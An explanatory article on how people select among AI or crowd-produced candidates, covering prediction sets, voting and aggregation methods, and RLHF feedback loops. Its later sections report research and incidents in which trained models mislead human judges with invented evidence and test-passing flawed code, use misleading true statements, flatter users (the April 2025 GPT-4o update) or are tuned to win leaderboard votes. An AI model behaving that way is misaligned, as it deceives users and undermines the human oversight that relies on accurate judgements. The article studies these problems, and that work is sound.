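A fixed number of items may be too many for an easy task and too few for a hard one. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested lists whose length varies with difficulty. They recruited 2,751 people online to label 1,200 noisy, distorted pictures, each showing one of 16 things, such as a chair, a truck or a bear. On their own, people were right 76.0% of the time. A classifier, which assigns a probability to each label, was right 84.8% of the time.

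The researchers built the lists with a method called *conformal prediction*, which works as follows:

1. Take some pictures with known labels, 120 in this study, and record the probability that the classifier gives to the right label for each one.
2. Decide how often the list should contain the right label, for example 90% of the time.
3. Set a cutoff that about 90% of the recorded probabilities reach. With 120 pictures, this is the 109th highest.
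4. For each new picture, list every label whose probability reaches the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.08. If the classifier gives "bear" a probability of 0.97, the list contains only "bear". If the four highest probabilities are 0.40, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.09, and the rest are below 0.08, the list contains those four labels. The 90% is an average over pictures similar to the original 120, so the lists for especially hard pictures may miss the right label more often.

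A higher percentage makes the lists longer, so they omit the right label less often but give the person more to choose from. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez compared lists of different lengths for pictures of similar difficulty, counting only lists that contained the right label. People were more accurate with shorter lists, except on easy pictures, where nearly everyone was right anyway. This result is clearer than the evidence on choice overload, perhaps because every picture had a right answer.

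To find the best percentage without testing each one separately, the researchers assumed that someone who finds the right label in a long list would also find it in any shorter list that still contains it. Each answer then gives evidence about many lists. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because it concerns what the same person would have done with a different list, but the search that used it found good settings faster than the standard methods did.

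### Forbidding choices outside the list

In the strict version of the system, people had to choose a label from the list. In the lenient version, they could also pick "Other" and enter any label. People were more accurate with the strict version at every competitive setting, even though only the lenient version let them correct a list that lacked the right label.

Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez explain this by noting that, in the lenient version, people found the right label outside the list less often than they gave a wrong answer when the right label was on it. This comparison doesn't isolate the harm done by letting people leave the list, because some of those wrong answers were on the list too, and the strict version would have allowed them. The difference in accuracy between the two versions is better evidence that people left the list too often.

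The result probably depends on how good the lists are. The classifier was more accurate than the people, and the researchers could control how often the lists contained the right label. With a poor classifier, a strict list would leave many people without the right label to choose. The participants were also ordinary people looking at distorted pictures, and a radiologist may know much better when to overrule a list.

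### People who would have been right without the list

A strict list can raise average accuracy and still make some decisions worse. Suppose a person would label 76 of 100 pictures correctly on her own. The list omits the right label for eight pictures, including four she would have labelled correctly. If it helps her with 15 others, she gets 87 right, but she gets those four wrong because of the list. If the pictures were medical scans, four patients would get a wrong diagnosis that she would have got right without the list.

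Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, measured this harm using the same picture data and an earlier set. Every setting that narrowed the choice caused some of it. There was also a trade-off between harm and accuracy, as the settings with the highest average accuracy exceeded the researchers' limit of harm on 1% of pictures.

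The method lets an organisation choose a limit on harm and find settings that should keep the average harm below it. It needs only people's unaided answers, so the organisation can estimate the harm before anyone uses the list. The estimate relies on the same uncheckable assumption about shorter lists. A weaker assumption, which an experiment can check, gives only a range, often a wide one.

### Leaving out options that people confuse

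The labels that a classifier ranks as most likely don't always make the best list for a person to choose from. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (De Toni, Okati and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three labels whose probabilities are 40%, 35% and 25%. The person never confuses the second label with the third, but she often mistakes either of them for the first. When the first label is right, she can only guess. A list of all three gives her an accuracy of 49%, and a list of the top two gives 41%. A list of the second and third gives 60%, even though it omits the most likely label, because she always recognises the right one when it is listed.

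Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, so De Toni and colleagues wrote a faster method that uses data on which labels people confuse. In one simulation, it put a label and the label people most often confuse it with on the same list a third to half as often as conformal prediction did. In a simulation with the noisy pictures, accuracy was 77.1% for people alone, 85.7% for the classifier alone, 91.9% for people using the best conformal lists, and 92.5% for people using the new method's lists. The simulated people behaved exactly as the new method assumes, so the gain with real people may be smaller.

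### What carries over to open-ended AI output

A classifier gives a probability to all 16 labels, so a long enough list always contains the right one, whereas a language model writes only a few of a practically unlimited number of possible answers, and asking for more may never produce a right one. An organisation can still measure the ceiling for a set of four or eight candidates, which is the share of tasks where at least one candidate is right. But if the model is unable to do one third of the tasks, no list length will raise that share to 90%.

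The case for forbidding outside choices is therefore weaker when the output is open-ended. If participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment had been allowed to name only what the chatbot suggested, at least 31% of their answers would have been wrong. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez leave applying their ideas to language models for future research.

De Toni and colleagues' method needs data on which answers people confuse, and an organisation rarely has this for new essays or patches. It may be able to collect such data for recurring tasks. For example, if customer service staff keep confusing two kinds of refund, a tool could present a question that separates the two cases before it drafts replies.

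Counting rescued and spoiled tasks requires only someone who can later say which candidates were right, not fixed labels. Independent judgement is harder with written answers than with pictures. A person labelling a picture can look at it before reading the list, but someone choosing among four written answers often learns about the problem from the answers. She could write down what a good answer must contain before reading any of them, but a weak selector may not know what to write.

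Hiding the machine's ranking also has a drawback. A random order may preserve the independence that makes a selector useful when her judgement is nearly as good as the machine's. But if her judgement is much worse, as in the example with φ = 0.3, the ranking is the best information she has, and a single recommended answer would serve her better than a shuffled list.

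## Many non-expert judges instead of one

An organisation without a strong selector can ask several weak ones and count their votes. In APEL, pooling several students' answers produced about half of the gain. But several people can approve the same wrong candidate, and their agreement then makes it look safer than it is.

### When a majority beats its members

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a majority is more reliable than a single voter. His *jury theorem* assumes that there is one right and one wrong answer, that all voters are equally accurate, and that they vote independently, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% if each voter is right more than half the time, but falls if each is right less than half the time.

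Suppose five judges are each right 60% of the time. Exactly three of them are right 34.6% of the time, four 25.9% and all five 7.8%, so the majority is right 68.3% of the time. Other group sizes give these results:

| Number of judges | Majority right if each judge is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each judge is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
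| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

With more than two candidates, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If 40% of people tend to pick the right candidate out of four and the rest split evenly among the other three, a large group will almost always choose correctly. Voting fails when a wrong candidate gets more votes than the right one, which can happen when the error is plausible.

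Judges can be right 60% of the time on average and still be misled by some tasks. Suppose they are right 70% of the time on four fifths of the tasks but only 20% of the time on the rest, where a wrong candidate looks better than the right one. A majority vote of five judges is then right 68% of the time, about the same as if they were 60% accurate on every task, so a pilot with five judges would hardly reveal the difference. With 25 judges, the vote is right only 79% of the time, compared with 85% if accuracy were uniform. Adding more judges can't raise this above 80%, because a large majority is almost certain to be wrong on the misleading tasks.

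The judges in this example never talk to each other, but their mistakes are *correlated*, meaning they tend to make mistakes on the same tasks. This can happen when judges went to the same school or lack the same piece of knowledge. Adding one judge with a different background can then help more than adding several similar ones.

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) cites research showing that people rarely do better by choosing among opinions than by averaging them, even though they like to choose. A manager with five opinions, for example, may prefer to pick the most convincing one.

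### Separating finding, fixing and checking

Before language models could write well, researchers experimented with candidates written by people, often through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks. For *Soylent*, Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2015) built a word processor that sent passages to these workers for shortening or proofreading. They estimated that about 30% of the workers' output on such open-ended tasks was poor. One worker proofreading a paragraph full of errors corrected only "comradeship", the one word that a browser would have underlined. Another replaced a single adjective with a long list of synonyms.

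Their solution, *Find-Fix-Verify*, divides the work among different people:

1. **Find.** About ten workers each mark at least one passage that needs work. The system keeps passages that at least 20% of them marked.
2. **Fix.** Three to five workers each rewrite a marked passage.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers see the rewrites in random order and vote for the best one or against the bad ones.

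Splitting the first two steps prevents workers from fixing only the easiest error. Asking several people for a rewrite makes it more likely that voters will have a good one to choose. If 30% of rewrites are bad and the errors are independent, all three rewrites in a set will be bad less than 3% of the time. Voters can't vote for their own work, and they see the rewrites in random order so that none has a systematic advantage from being first.

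In a test on five texts with 49 errors, the workers found 33, and the chosen rewrites corrected 29 of those. But 28 of the 62 different corrections that workers suggested (45%) were ungrammatical. Bernstein and colleagues conclude that workers are much better at checking text than at writing it. The two results are only roughly comparable, because a grammatical suggestion can still leave the original error in place, but the vote clearly removed many bad suggestions.

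Voting didn't help with the 16 errors that nobody had flagged. The four flagged errors that remained were each next to a more obvious error, which the workers had fixed instead. Workers also didn't know what a GUI (graphical user interface) was, so they couldn't tell that a writer had meant the plural. Kittur (2015), in a commentary published with the paper, adds that the method has trouble with changes that affect large or widely separated parts of a text. Reviewers of long AI-written documents may have the same trouble if each sees only one passage.

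### Working alone or building on earlier answers

In *Exploring Iterative and Parallel Human Computation Processes*, Little, Chilton and colleagues (2010) compared a parallel process, in which people produced candidates alone, with an iterative one, in which each person saw what earlier workers had done and could improve on it.

One task was to read 12 passages of badly blurred text, with 16 workers per passage in each version. For each word, the system chose the most common guess:

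| | Parallel | Iterative |
|---|---|---|
| Words right when the most common guess wins | 62% | 65% |
| Words right with a perfect selector | 76% | 71% |

Iteration seemed slightly better with voting, but working alone seemed to produce higher best-case accuracy. Neither difference is statistically significant. One passage shows how iteration can go wrong. It began "Please do not touch anything in this house", but early workers guessed "Please do ask", and later ones filled in words that fitted this guess. After 16 workers, only 30% of the words were right. Several people who worked alone read the same passage almost perfectly.

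A similar pattern appeared when workers invented names for six fictional companies. Those who saw earlier suggestions produced slightly better names on average (6.4 versus 6.2 out of 10), but people working alone produced the best-rated name for four of the six companies. When the first worker used "chat" in every name for an online chat company, the next two did the same.

Iterative image descriptions scored 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for parallel ones. The iterative descriptions were longer, which was enough to explain the difference. Building on earlier work may be best for tasks that mainly require adding facts, but it is probably safer to let people work alone first when a task requires one correct reading or one excellent idea.

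### Translations by people who aren't translators

Voting on single words is easy because people can give exactly the same answer, but two translators rarely write the same sentence, so someone has to rank the alternatives. In *Crowdsourcing Translation*, Zaidan and Callison-Burch (2011) collected four English translations of each of 1,792 Urdu sentences from Mechanical Turk workers, paying 10 cents per translation. Five workers in the United States then ranked the four by fluency, which requires no knowledge of Urdu.

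The researchers measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation by how many words and phrases it shares with professional translations of the same text. The ceiling here comes from choosing the highest-scoring of the four translations for each sentence:

| Translation used | BLEU score | Share of headroom captured |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the crowd's translations | 28.1 | 0% |
| The one most similar to the other three | 34.4 | 40% |
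| The one that workers ranked best | 36.6 | 54% |
| The one chosen by a statistical model | 38.0 | 63% |
| The highest-scoring one (the ceiling) | 43.8 | 100% |

The model combined the workers' rankings with other information, such as how natural the English was and how well each translator had done on a sample with professional translations. Its score rose to 39.1 when it could also choose among versions that other workers had edited. Professional translators scored 42.4 when measured against each other.

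Judges who see only the English can still be misled. One worker translated a headline about America adopting a new Iran strategy as "Barak Obam will do a new policy with Iran". Another, apparently as a joke, wrote that Obama and America "weave new evil strategies against Iran". The second translation reads better but changes the meaning. BLEU measures meaning only indirectly, so the scores don't show how many such errors the judges let through.

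When the researchers considered only edits of the translation that workers had ranked best, the score was 38.7, almost as high as with all the edits. They therefore recommend collecting several translations, ranking them, and then editing only the best. An organisation could do the same with AI drafts, whose flaws may be harder to see because they are usually fluent.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

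Zaidan and Callison-Burch used professional translations to find out which workers were reliable. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Their application was medical records, but the method works whenever several people judge many of the same items. In a typical version, the computer does the following:

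1. It treats the majority's answer on each item as provisionally right.
2. It estimates how often each judge approves right candidates and how often the judge approves wrong ones.
3. It uses these rates to recalculate the probability that each candidate is right.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

The result can overrule a majority. Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example with two categories, which could stand for right and wrong candidates. Suppose 20% of candidates are right, and the estimated rates for three judges are:

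| Judge | Approves right candidates | Approves wrong candidates | Verdict on this candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 75% | 40% | Approve |
| Second | 65% | 30% | Approve |
| Third | 90% | 20% | Reject |

The probability that a candidate is right and gets these three verdicts is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975. The probability that it is wrong and gets them is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The candidate therefore has only an 11% chance of being right, although two of the three judges approved it. This is partly because right candidates are rare. If half of all candidates were right, the chance would be 34%, so the third judge's rejection would still outweigh the two approvals.

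The method gives no weight to people who answer without looking, because they are equally likely to approve right and wrong candidates. It can use the answers of someone who is usually wrong by reversing them. Passonneau and Carpenter used the method to label the meanings of words in sentences, with up to 25 crowd workers per item. They collected the labels for less than half the cost of trained annotators, and most of the estimated labels had high certainty.

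That certainty depends on assuming that the judges' errors are independent once the right answer is given. Suppose five reviewers examine 100 login programs, 30 of which store passwords insecurely. Four reviewers know nothing about password storage and approve all 100. The fifth, a security expert, rejects the 30 insecure ones. The majority approves everything, so the computer provisionally treats all 100 programs as right and estimates that the expert wrongly rejects 30% of right programs. Repeating the calculation changes nothing, so the only competent reviewer is left with the worst estimated error rate.

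High agreement can't reveal this problem, since people who make the same mistake agree. Passonneau and Carpenter saw this in an earlier project in which annotators tended to overlook the same hard-to-spot names. *Exploiting Worker Correlation for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (Li, Rubinstein and Cohn, 2019) proposes a model that allows for some correlation between workers. But even such a model needs some evidence of which group is right, which a few candidates checked by an expert can provide. In the login example, one program known to be insecure would be enough to show that four reviewers had missed the flaw.

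### When the minority knows something

A minority that is right may know that most people will disagree. Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, use this to identify the minority's answer without any record of who has been reliable. They ask each person for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then select the *surprisingly popular* answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

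For example, when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes and expect nearly everyone to agree. Those who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no but expect to be in the minority. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted on average, so the method selects it. Weighting the votes by confidence doesn't help, because both sides are about equally confident.

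The same could happen with AI-written code. Suppose 70% of reviewers approve an insecure program and predict that 90% of reviewers will approve it. The other 30% spot the flaw but predict that 80% will miss it. The average prediction is 87% approval, but actual approval is 70%, so rejection is surprisingly popular.

If only 5% of reviewers had spotted the flaw and everyone made the same predictions as before, the average prediction would be 89.5% and actual approval 95%, so the method would select approval. It selects rejection only if enough reviewers spot the flaw to bring actual approval below the average prediction.

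Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, skin lesions and the prices of artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The reduction ranged from 48% on state capitals to 14% on general knowledge. On most of the general-knowledge questions, people predicted that answers would split almost evenly, so the predictions were unlikely to change the result.

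The art experiment shows how a vote can lose information that individuals have. When art professionals saw a work worth $100,000, each had about a 30% chance of recognising that it was worth more than $30,000, but the majority did so only 10% of the time. Each professional reasonably took into account that most artworks are cheap, so the vote counted this shared knowledge many times. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed to classify a work as high-priced from 50% to about 25%.

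An organisation could try this by adding just one question to a review form. But reviewers must take the prediction seriously, and someone who wants a particular candidate to win could deliberately predict too few votes for it. Prelec and colleagues suggest rewarding accurate predictions to discourage this.

### Insecure answers on Stack Overflow

Users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, were voting on code years before AI could write it. They vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one as accepted. In *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?*, Chen, Fischer and colleagues (2019) examined 1,429 answers with security-related Java code and classified 644 of them (45%) as insecure.

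The votes didn't screen out the insecure answers, which had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. This doesn't show that users generally preferred insecure code, because the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.97) and a few very popular answers can raise an average a lot.

Acceptance was no better a guide to security, since askers had accepted 38% of the secure answers and 37% of the insecure ones. Among answers by "trusted users", whose high reputation scores give them extra privileges on the site, 34% were insecure. Repetition wasn't a sign of security either, since insecure pieces of code had slightly more near-copies on average than secure ones.

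One common piece of insecure code turned off the check that a program is connected to the right server. This removes the error messages and makes the connection work, as the asker wanted, but it also lets an attacker pose as the server and read the data. Chen and colleagues found 32 near-copies of this code in the largest insecure group, and askers had accepted 13 of them. For 25 of the 32, neither the answer nor the comments mentioned the danger.

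Some voters may have judged correctly by the standards of their time, because the flaws in certain methods became widely known only in 2011 or 2012. But in every year of the sample, at least 41% of the answers were insecure, so hindsight can't explain the whole result. Another study, described in The Register's *Java security plagued by crappy docs, complex APIs, bad advice* (2017), also found accepted answers that recommended outdated security functions or disabling protections.

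The voters also weren't independent. They could see an answer's current score, and early votes can attract later ones, as download counts did in the Music Lab experiment. But hiding the scores wouldn't have solved the main problem, which is that people were voting on whether the code worked, not whether it was secure. A separate vote on security by people who know the subject would have been more useful than any number of extra votes on whether the code worked. Votes on chatbot answers may have the same weakness when a flaw doesn't show in the text.

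### Judges who consult the same AI

A crowd can lose its independence without any contact between its members if they all ask the same chatbot. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes this as a new kind of social influence, in which many people privately consult a single authoritative source. Suppose workers are right 60% of the time on their own, a chatbot is right 70% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If 11 workers vote, the results are:

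| How often each worker copies the chatbot | One worker is right | Majority of 11 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 60% | 75% |
| Half the time | 65% | 72% |
| Always | 70% | 70% |

With the chatbot, each worker becomes more accurate but the group becomes less accurate. An organisation that checks only individual accuracy would think the chatbot had improved the panel. If all 11 workers copy the chatbot, the organisation is paying them for an answer it could get from the chatbot alone.

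Zaidan and Callison-Burch faced a similar problem in 2011. They suspected that their first group of workers had used translation software, so they showed later workers the Urdu sentences as images that couldn't be pasted into it. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites evidence that such measures reduce crowd workers' use of language models but don't eliminate it.

Sometimes the organisation itself shows judges the AI's answer. In an experiment with 410 crowd workers, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that showing them a language model's suggested labels didn't make them faster but did make them more confident. They also adopted many of the suggestions. When the researchers graded a model against these labels, it scored much higher than against labels from unaided workers. The tasks were subjective, so this doesn't prove that the workers became less accurate. But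 a company that treats people's approval of an AI's answers as independent evidence will probably overestimate the AI's quality.

AI judges could replace the crowd, but they often share mistakes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that language models agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, while 165 crowd workers agreed with the annotators less. However, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) point out in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that AI judges' common training data and designs violate the independence assumption behind both majority voting and Dawid and Skene's method. Combining their verdicts as if they were independent can produce wrong answers that seem nearly certain.

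The crowd workers' disagreements were still informative, because they disagreed more about texts on which the human annotators had also split. A team could therefore use divided votes to decide which candidates an expert should examine, even if it doesn't trust the majority to choose among them. This wouldn't catch plausible errors that everyone approves.

AI help doesn't always make people's mistakes more alike. In an experiment on cancer diagnosis, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) compared people who never had AI help with people who had it for the first 15 cases and then worked alone. On the next 15 cases, the people who had been helped scored 18.4 on a measure of shared errors, while those who had never had help scored 31.9. Shared errors also reduced the helped group's collective accuracy less. The timing of the help mattered. Another group, which had AI help during training, became more accurate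 individually but lost slightly more collective accuracy to shared errors than the group without AI. The results suggest that a panel can learn from an AI and still be useful as a panel if its members make their final judgements without it.

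## When users' choices train the next model

In the cases so far, a selector's bad choice spoiled one result but did not change the model. Many AI companies also use people's choices as training data, so the next model can learn a mistake that selectors often make and repeat it for everyone who uses it.

### From a choice to a new model

The usual method is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF):

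1. A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks one.
2. The company collects many such choices and trains a *reward model* to predict them. The reward model gives every answer a score.
3. The original model writes more answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The company releases the new model, and users' reactions to its answers can go into the next round.

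If answer A has a score of a and answer B a score of b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

e^a / (e^a + e^b)

This is the *Bradley-Terry model*. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%.

Companies usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Ferbach and colleagues explain that, with this penalty, the ideal model's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user in 20% of its answers, and people prefer the flattering answer 60% of the time. If β is 0.2, the trained chatbot flatters in 65% of its answers. If β is 0.1, it flatters in 94%, although people still prefer the plain answer 40% of the time.

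Even rare biases in users' choices can matter. *From Lists to Emojis* reports that biased data making up less than 1% of the total is enough to introduce a significant bias towards a particular format.

A reward model is an imperfect copy of human judgement, so optimising too hard for its score can lower quality, as with best-of-N. But even a perfect copy would reproduce people's mistakes.

### Wrong answers that became more convincing

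*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this kind of training makes errors harder to spot. In one task, a model answered a question about a long passage by picking one of two options and arguing for it. In the other, it wrote a program for a difficult problem. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers and had three minutes for each. Ten students with experience in Python judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run it on their own tests. The judges didn't know whether an answer or program came from the model before or after training.

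For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained to imitate people who had judged similar arguments without a time limit and the other trained to imitate public votes on chatbot answers. The researchers had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. Passing those tests correlated with the students' verdicts (0.59) about as well as the students' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

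| Before → after training | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, public votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers that judges approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Judges' verdict was wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In programming, approvals and wrong verdicts both rose by about 14 points, as they would if all the extra approvals had gone to wrong programs. In the first reading test, the judges ended up wrong more than half the time.

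According to the paper's summary, false acceptance rose by 24.1% on reading questions and 18.3% on programming. These are percentage points, from the first and last columns of the table. They cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase can't be due to the model getting different questions wrong.

The judges tried at least as hard with the trained models, and the students spent slightly longer on each program, 558 seconds instead of 540. But wrong answers to the reading questions now had more consistent arguments and more believable invented evidence. Before training, wrong programs usually failed the first test a student wrote, while after training some passed all of the student's tests. They were also harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models became more accurate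 and their errors misled judges far less often.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of this. In their view, the bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for a model to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead people.

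One failed replication doesn't show whether the other experiments' results hold, but the figures of 24.1 and 18.3 points are a poor guide to the effects of commercial training. The models were also small and from 2023, and rewarding them for passing the two easiest tests encourages programs that pass only easy tests.

A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), measured people's decisions instead of their verdicts. People used an AI assistant in a simulated marketplace, and the researchers estimated how much each kind of misleading language worsened their decisions. One kind was *paltering*, or misleading someone with true statements, which a person will not catch by checking whether each sentence is true. Before RLHF, paltering and unverified claims did similar harm. After RLHF, paltering became more harmful and vague wording became less harmful.

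### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was part of a product with 500 million weekly users. The company finished releasing an update to the model on April 25, 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

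The update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this addition, combined with changes involving the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations and more recent training data, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment, so it isn't certain how much the button ratings contributed to the flattery.

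Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Both this comparison and the company's automated tests gave good results. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its changed tone, but none explicitly reported flattery, and OpenAI's release checks included no test for it. The company relied on the favourable results and released the model despite the testers' unease.

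The comparison with users was poorly suited to detecting flattery. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and how much people used the chatbot. If people like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more and also do better in a test that counts such ratings. An independent check would have had to measure something else, such as whether users still thought the advice was good a month later.

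By the Sunday after the release, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It then promised to add tests for flattery and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user comparisons look good. It also planned to let users who wanted to give feedback try some models before release. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

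### What public votes reward

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is a website where anyone can enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. It ranks the models with a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. Developers use the rankings in advertising, and the votes can be used to train models, as in one of the experiments by Wen and colleagues.

*Does style matter?* (2024), by the site's organisers, LMSYS, measured how much the votes depend on presentation. It added differences in length and formatting to the formula, so that part of a model's success could be attributed to style rather than strength. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. In an otherwise even contest, an answer that is one unit longer on the relative length scale wins 56% of the time.

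After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. But longer answers may also be better, for example because they explain their reasoning, and the correction would then penalise models for giving better answers. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and proposed randomised trials to separate the effect of length from that of quality.

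Tone also affects users' choices. In LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, though this figure doesn't adjust for which models wrote them. Emojis made almost no difference once the analysis adjusted for length, formatting and tone. But very negative answers beat negative ones 65% of the time. LMArena's example of a very negative answer bluntly tells a user that nobody ever transported Egypt across the Golden Gate Bridge, so some of these answers may have won because they corrected a false assumption.

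Some voters also reward the appearance of evidence. *Search Arena* (2025), a study of chatbots that search the web, found that irrelevant citations raised an answer's chances of winning a vote almost as much as supporting ones did (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Training a model on these votes would do little to make it check its sources.

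Voters on scientific questions seem to be more careful. *SciArena* (2025), which collects votes on answers based on scientific literature, found a clear preference for citations that supported the text, and its length coefficient was only 0.141. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found that people preferred varied citations to numerous ones and penalised answers whose citations didn't match the reference list. Length still had a strong effect in that study, shifting the win rate by 21.4%.

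### When developers aim for the votes

An experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick did well on the LMArena leaderboard in April 2025. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then added the publicly available version and changed its rules. The experimental version was also among the models that dropped when LMArena corrected for tone.

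*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta tested 27 private variants before the release of Llama 4. Testing many variants and publishing only the best score inflates the result, because the top scorer has usually benefited from luck. When the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model, the copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them.

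Arena replied that this difference is within the normal margin of error. It is, but a developer can exploit such errors by testing many variants. Arena's better objection is that the advantage is small. It estimates the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to disappear as new votes arrive. It also argues that helping developers find their best model is good. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes.

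Singh and colleagues also trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of data from the site:

| Share of training data from the site | Wins against Llama 3.1 8B on prompts from the site | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The models became much better at answering Arena's prompts without knowing more. Arena objects that an AI judge picked the winners, so the experiment doesn't show that the models would gain human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that the test's rankings closely match Arena's own. Several of them work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

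The gain could have value, since people who ask similar questions may like the answers better. But the site's visitors aren't typical of all users. In a sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions mentioned *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer.

### Image generators whose users keep one picture

A company can train on people's choices without building a reward model. The JourneyDB dataset, for example, contains only Midjourney pictures that users liked enough to request in a larger size. Ferbach and colleagues studied what happens if a developer trains a new model on such pictures, lets users choose among its outputs, and repeats the process.

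In the simplest case, there are two kinds of pictures, and users never change their minds. Suppose 10% of a model's pictures are glossy and 90% are plain, and users who see one of each keep the glossy one two times out of three. If p is the share of glossy pictures and users choose from two, the share among the pictures they keep is

p² + 2p(1 − p) × 2/3 = p + p(1 − p)/3

A model that learns this share exactly will make 13% of its pictures glossy. The next one will make 17%. The effect is faster if users choose from more pictures:

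| Share of glossy pictures | Users choose from two | From four | From very many |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| After one round | 13% | 15% | 18% |
| After five rounds | 34% | 57% | 78% |
| After ten rounds | 73% | 95% | 99% |

With very many pictures, the ratio of glossy to plain pictures doubles in each round. Ferbach and colleagues show that, in this limit, t rounds of retraining have the same result as RLHF with β = 1/t, so each additional round is like weakening the penalty for moving away from the original model.

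They also prove that the average appeal of the pictures rises every round until it reaches the maximum. To measure appeal, let a plain picture count as 1 and a glossy one as 2, in line with the two-to-one preference. The average rises from 1.10 to 1.13 in the first round if users choose from two. In general, the increase is at least

(K − 1)/K × variance of appeal / highest appeal

where K is the number of pictures users choose from. Here that guarantees an increase of 0.0225, and the actual one is 0.03. The process stops only when all the pictures are equally appealing, because there is then no variance left.

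Plain pictures eventually disappear, even though users would still choose them a third of the time if they were offered. Variety can survive among the favourites. For example, if users like glossy cats and glossy boats equally, the model keeps making both in their original proportions. This assumes that each new model learns its training data perfectly. A real model may lose more variety through learning errors.

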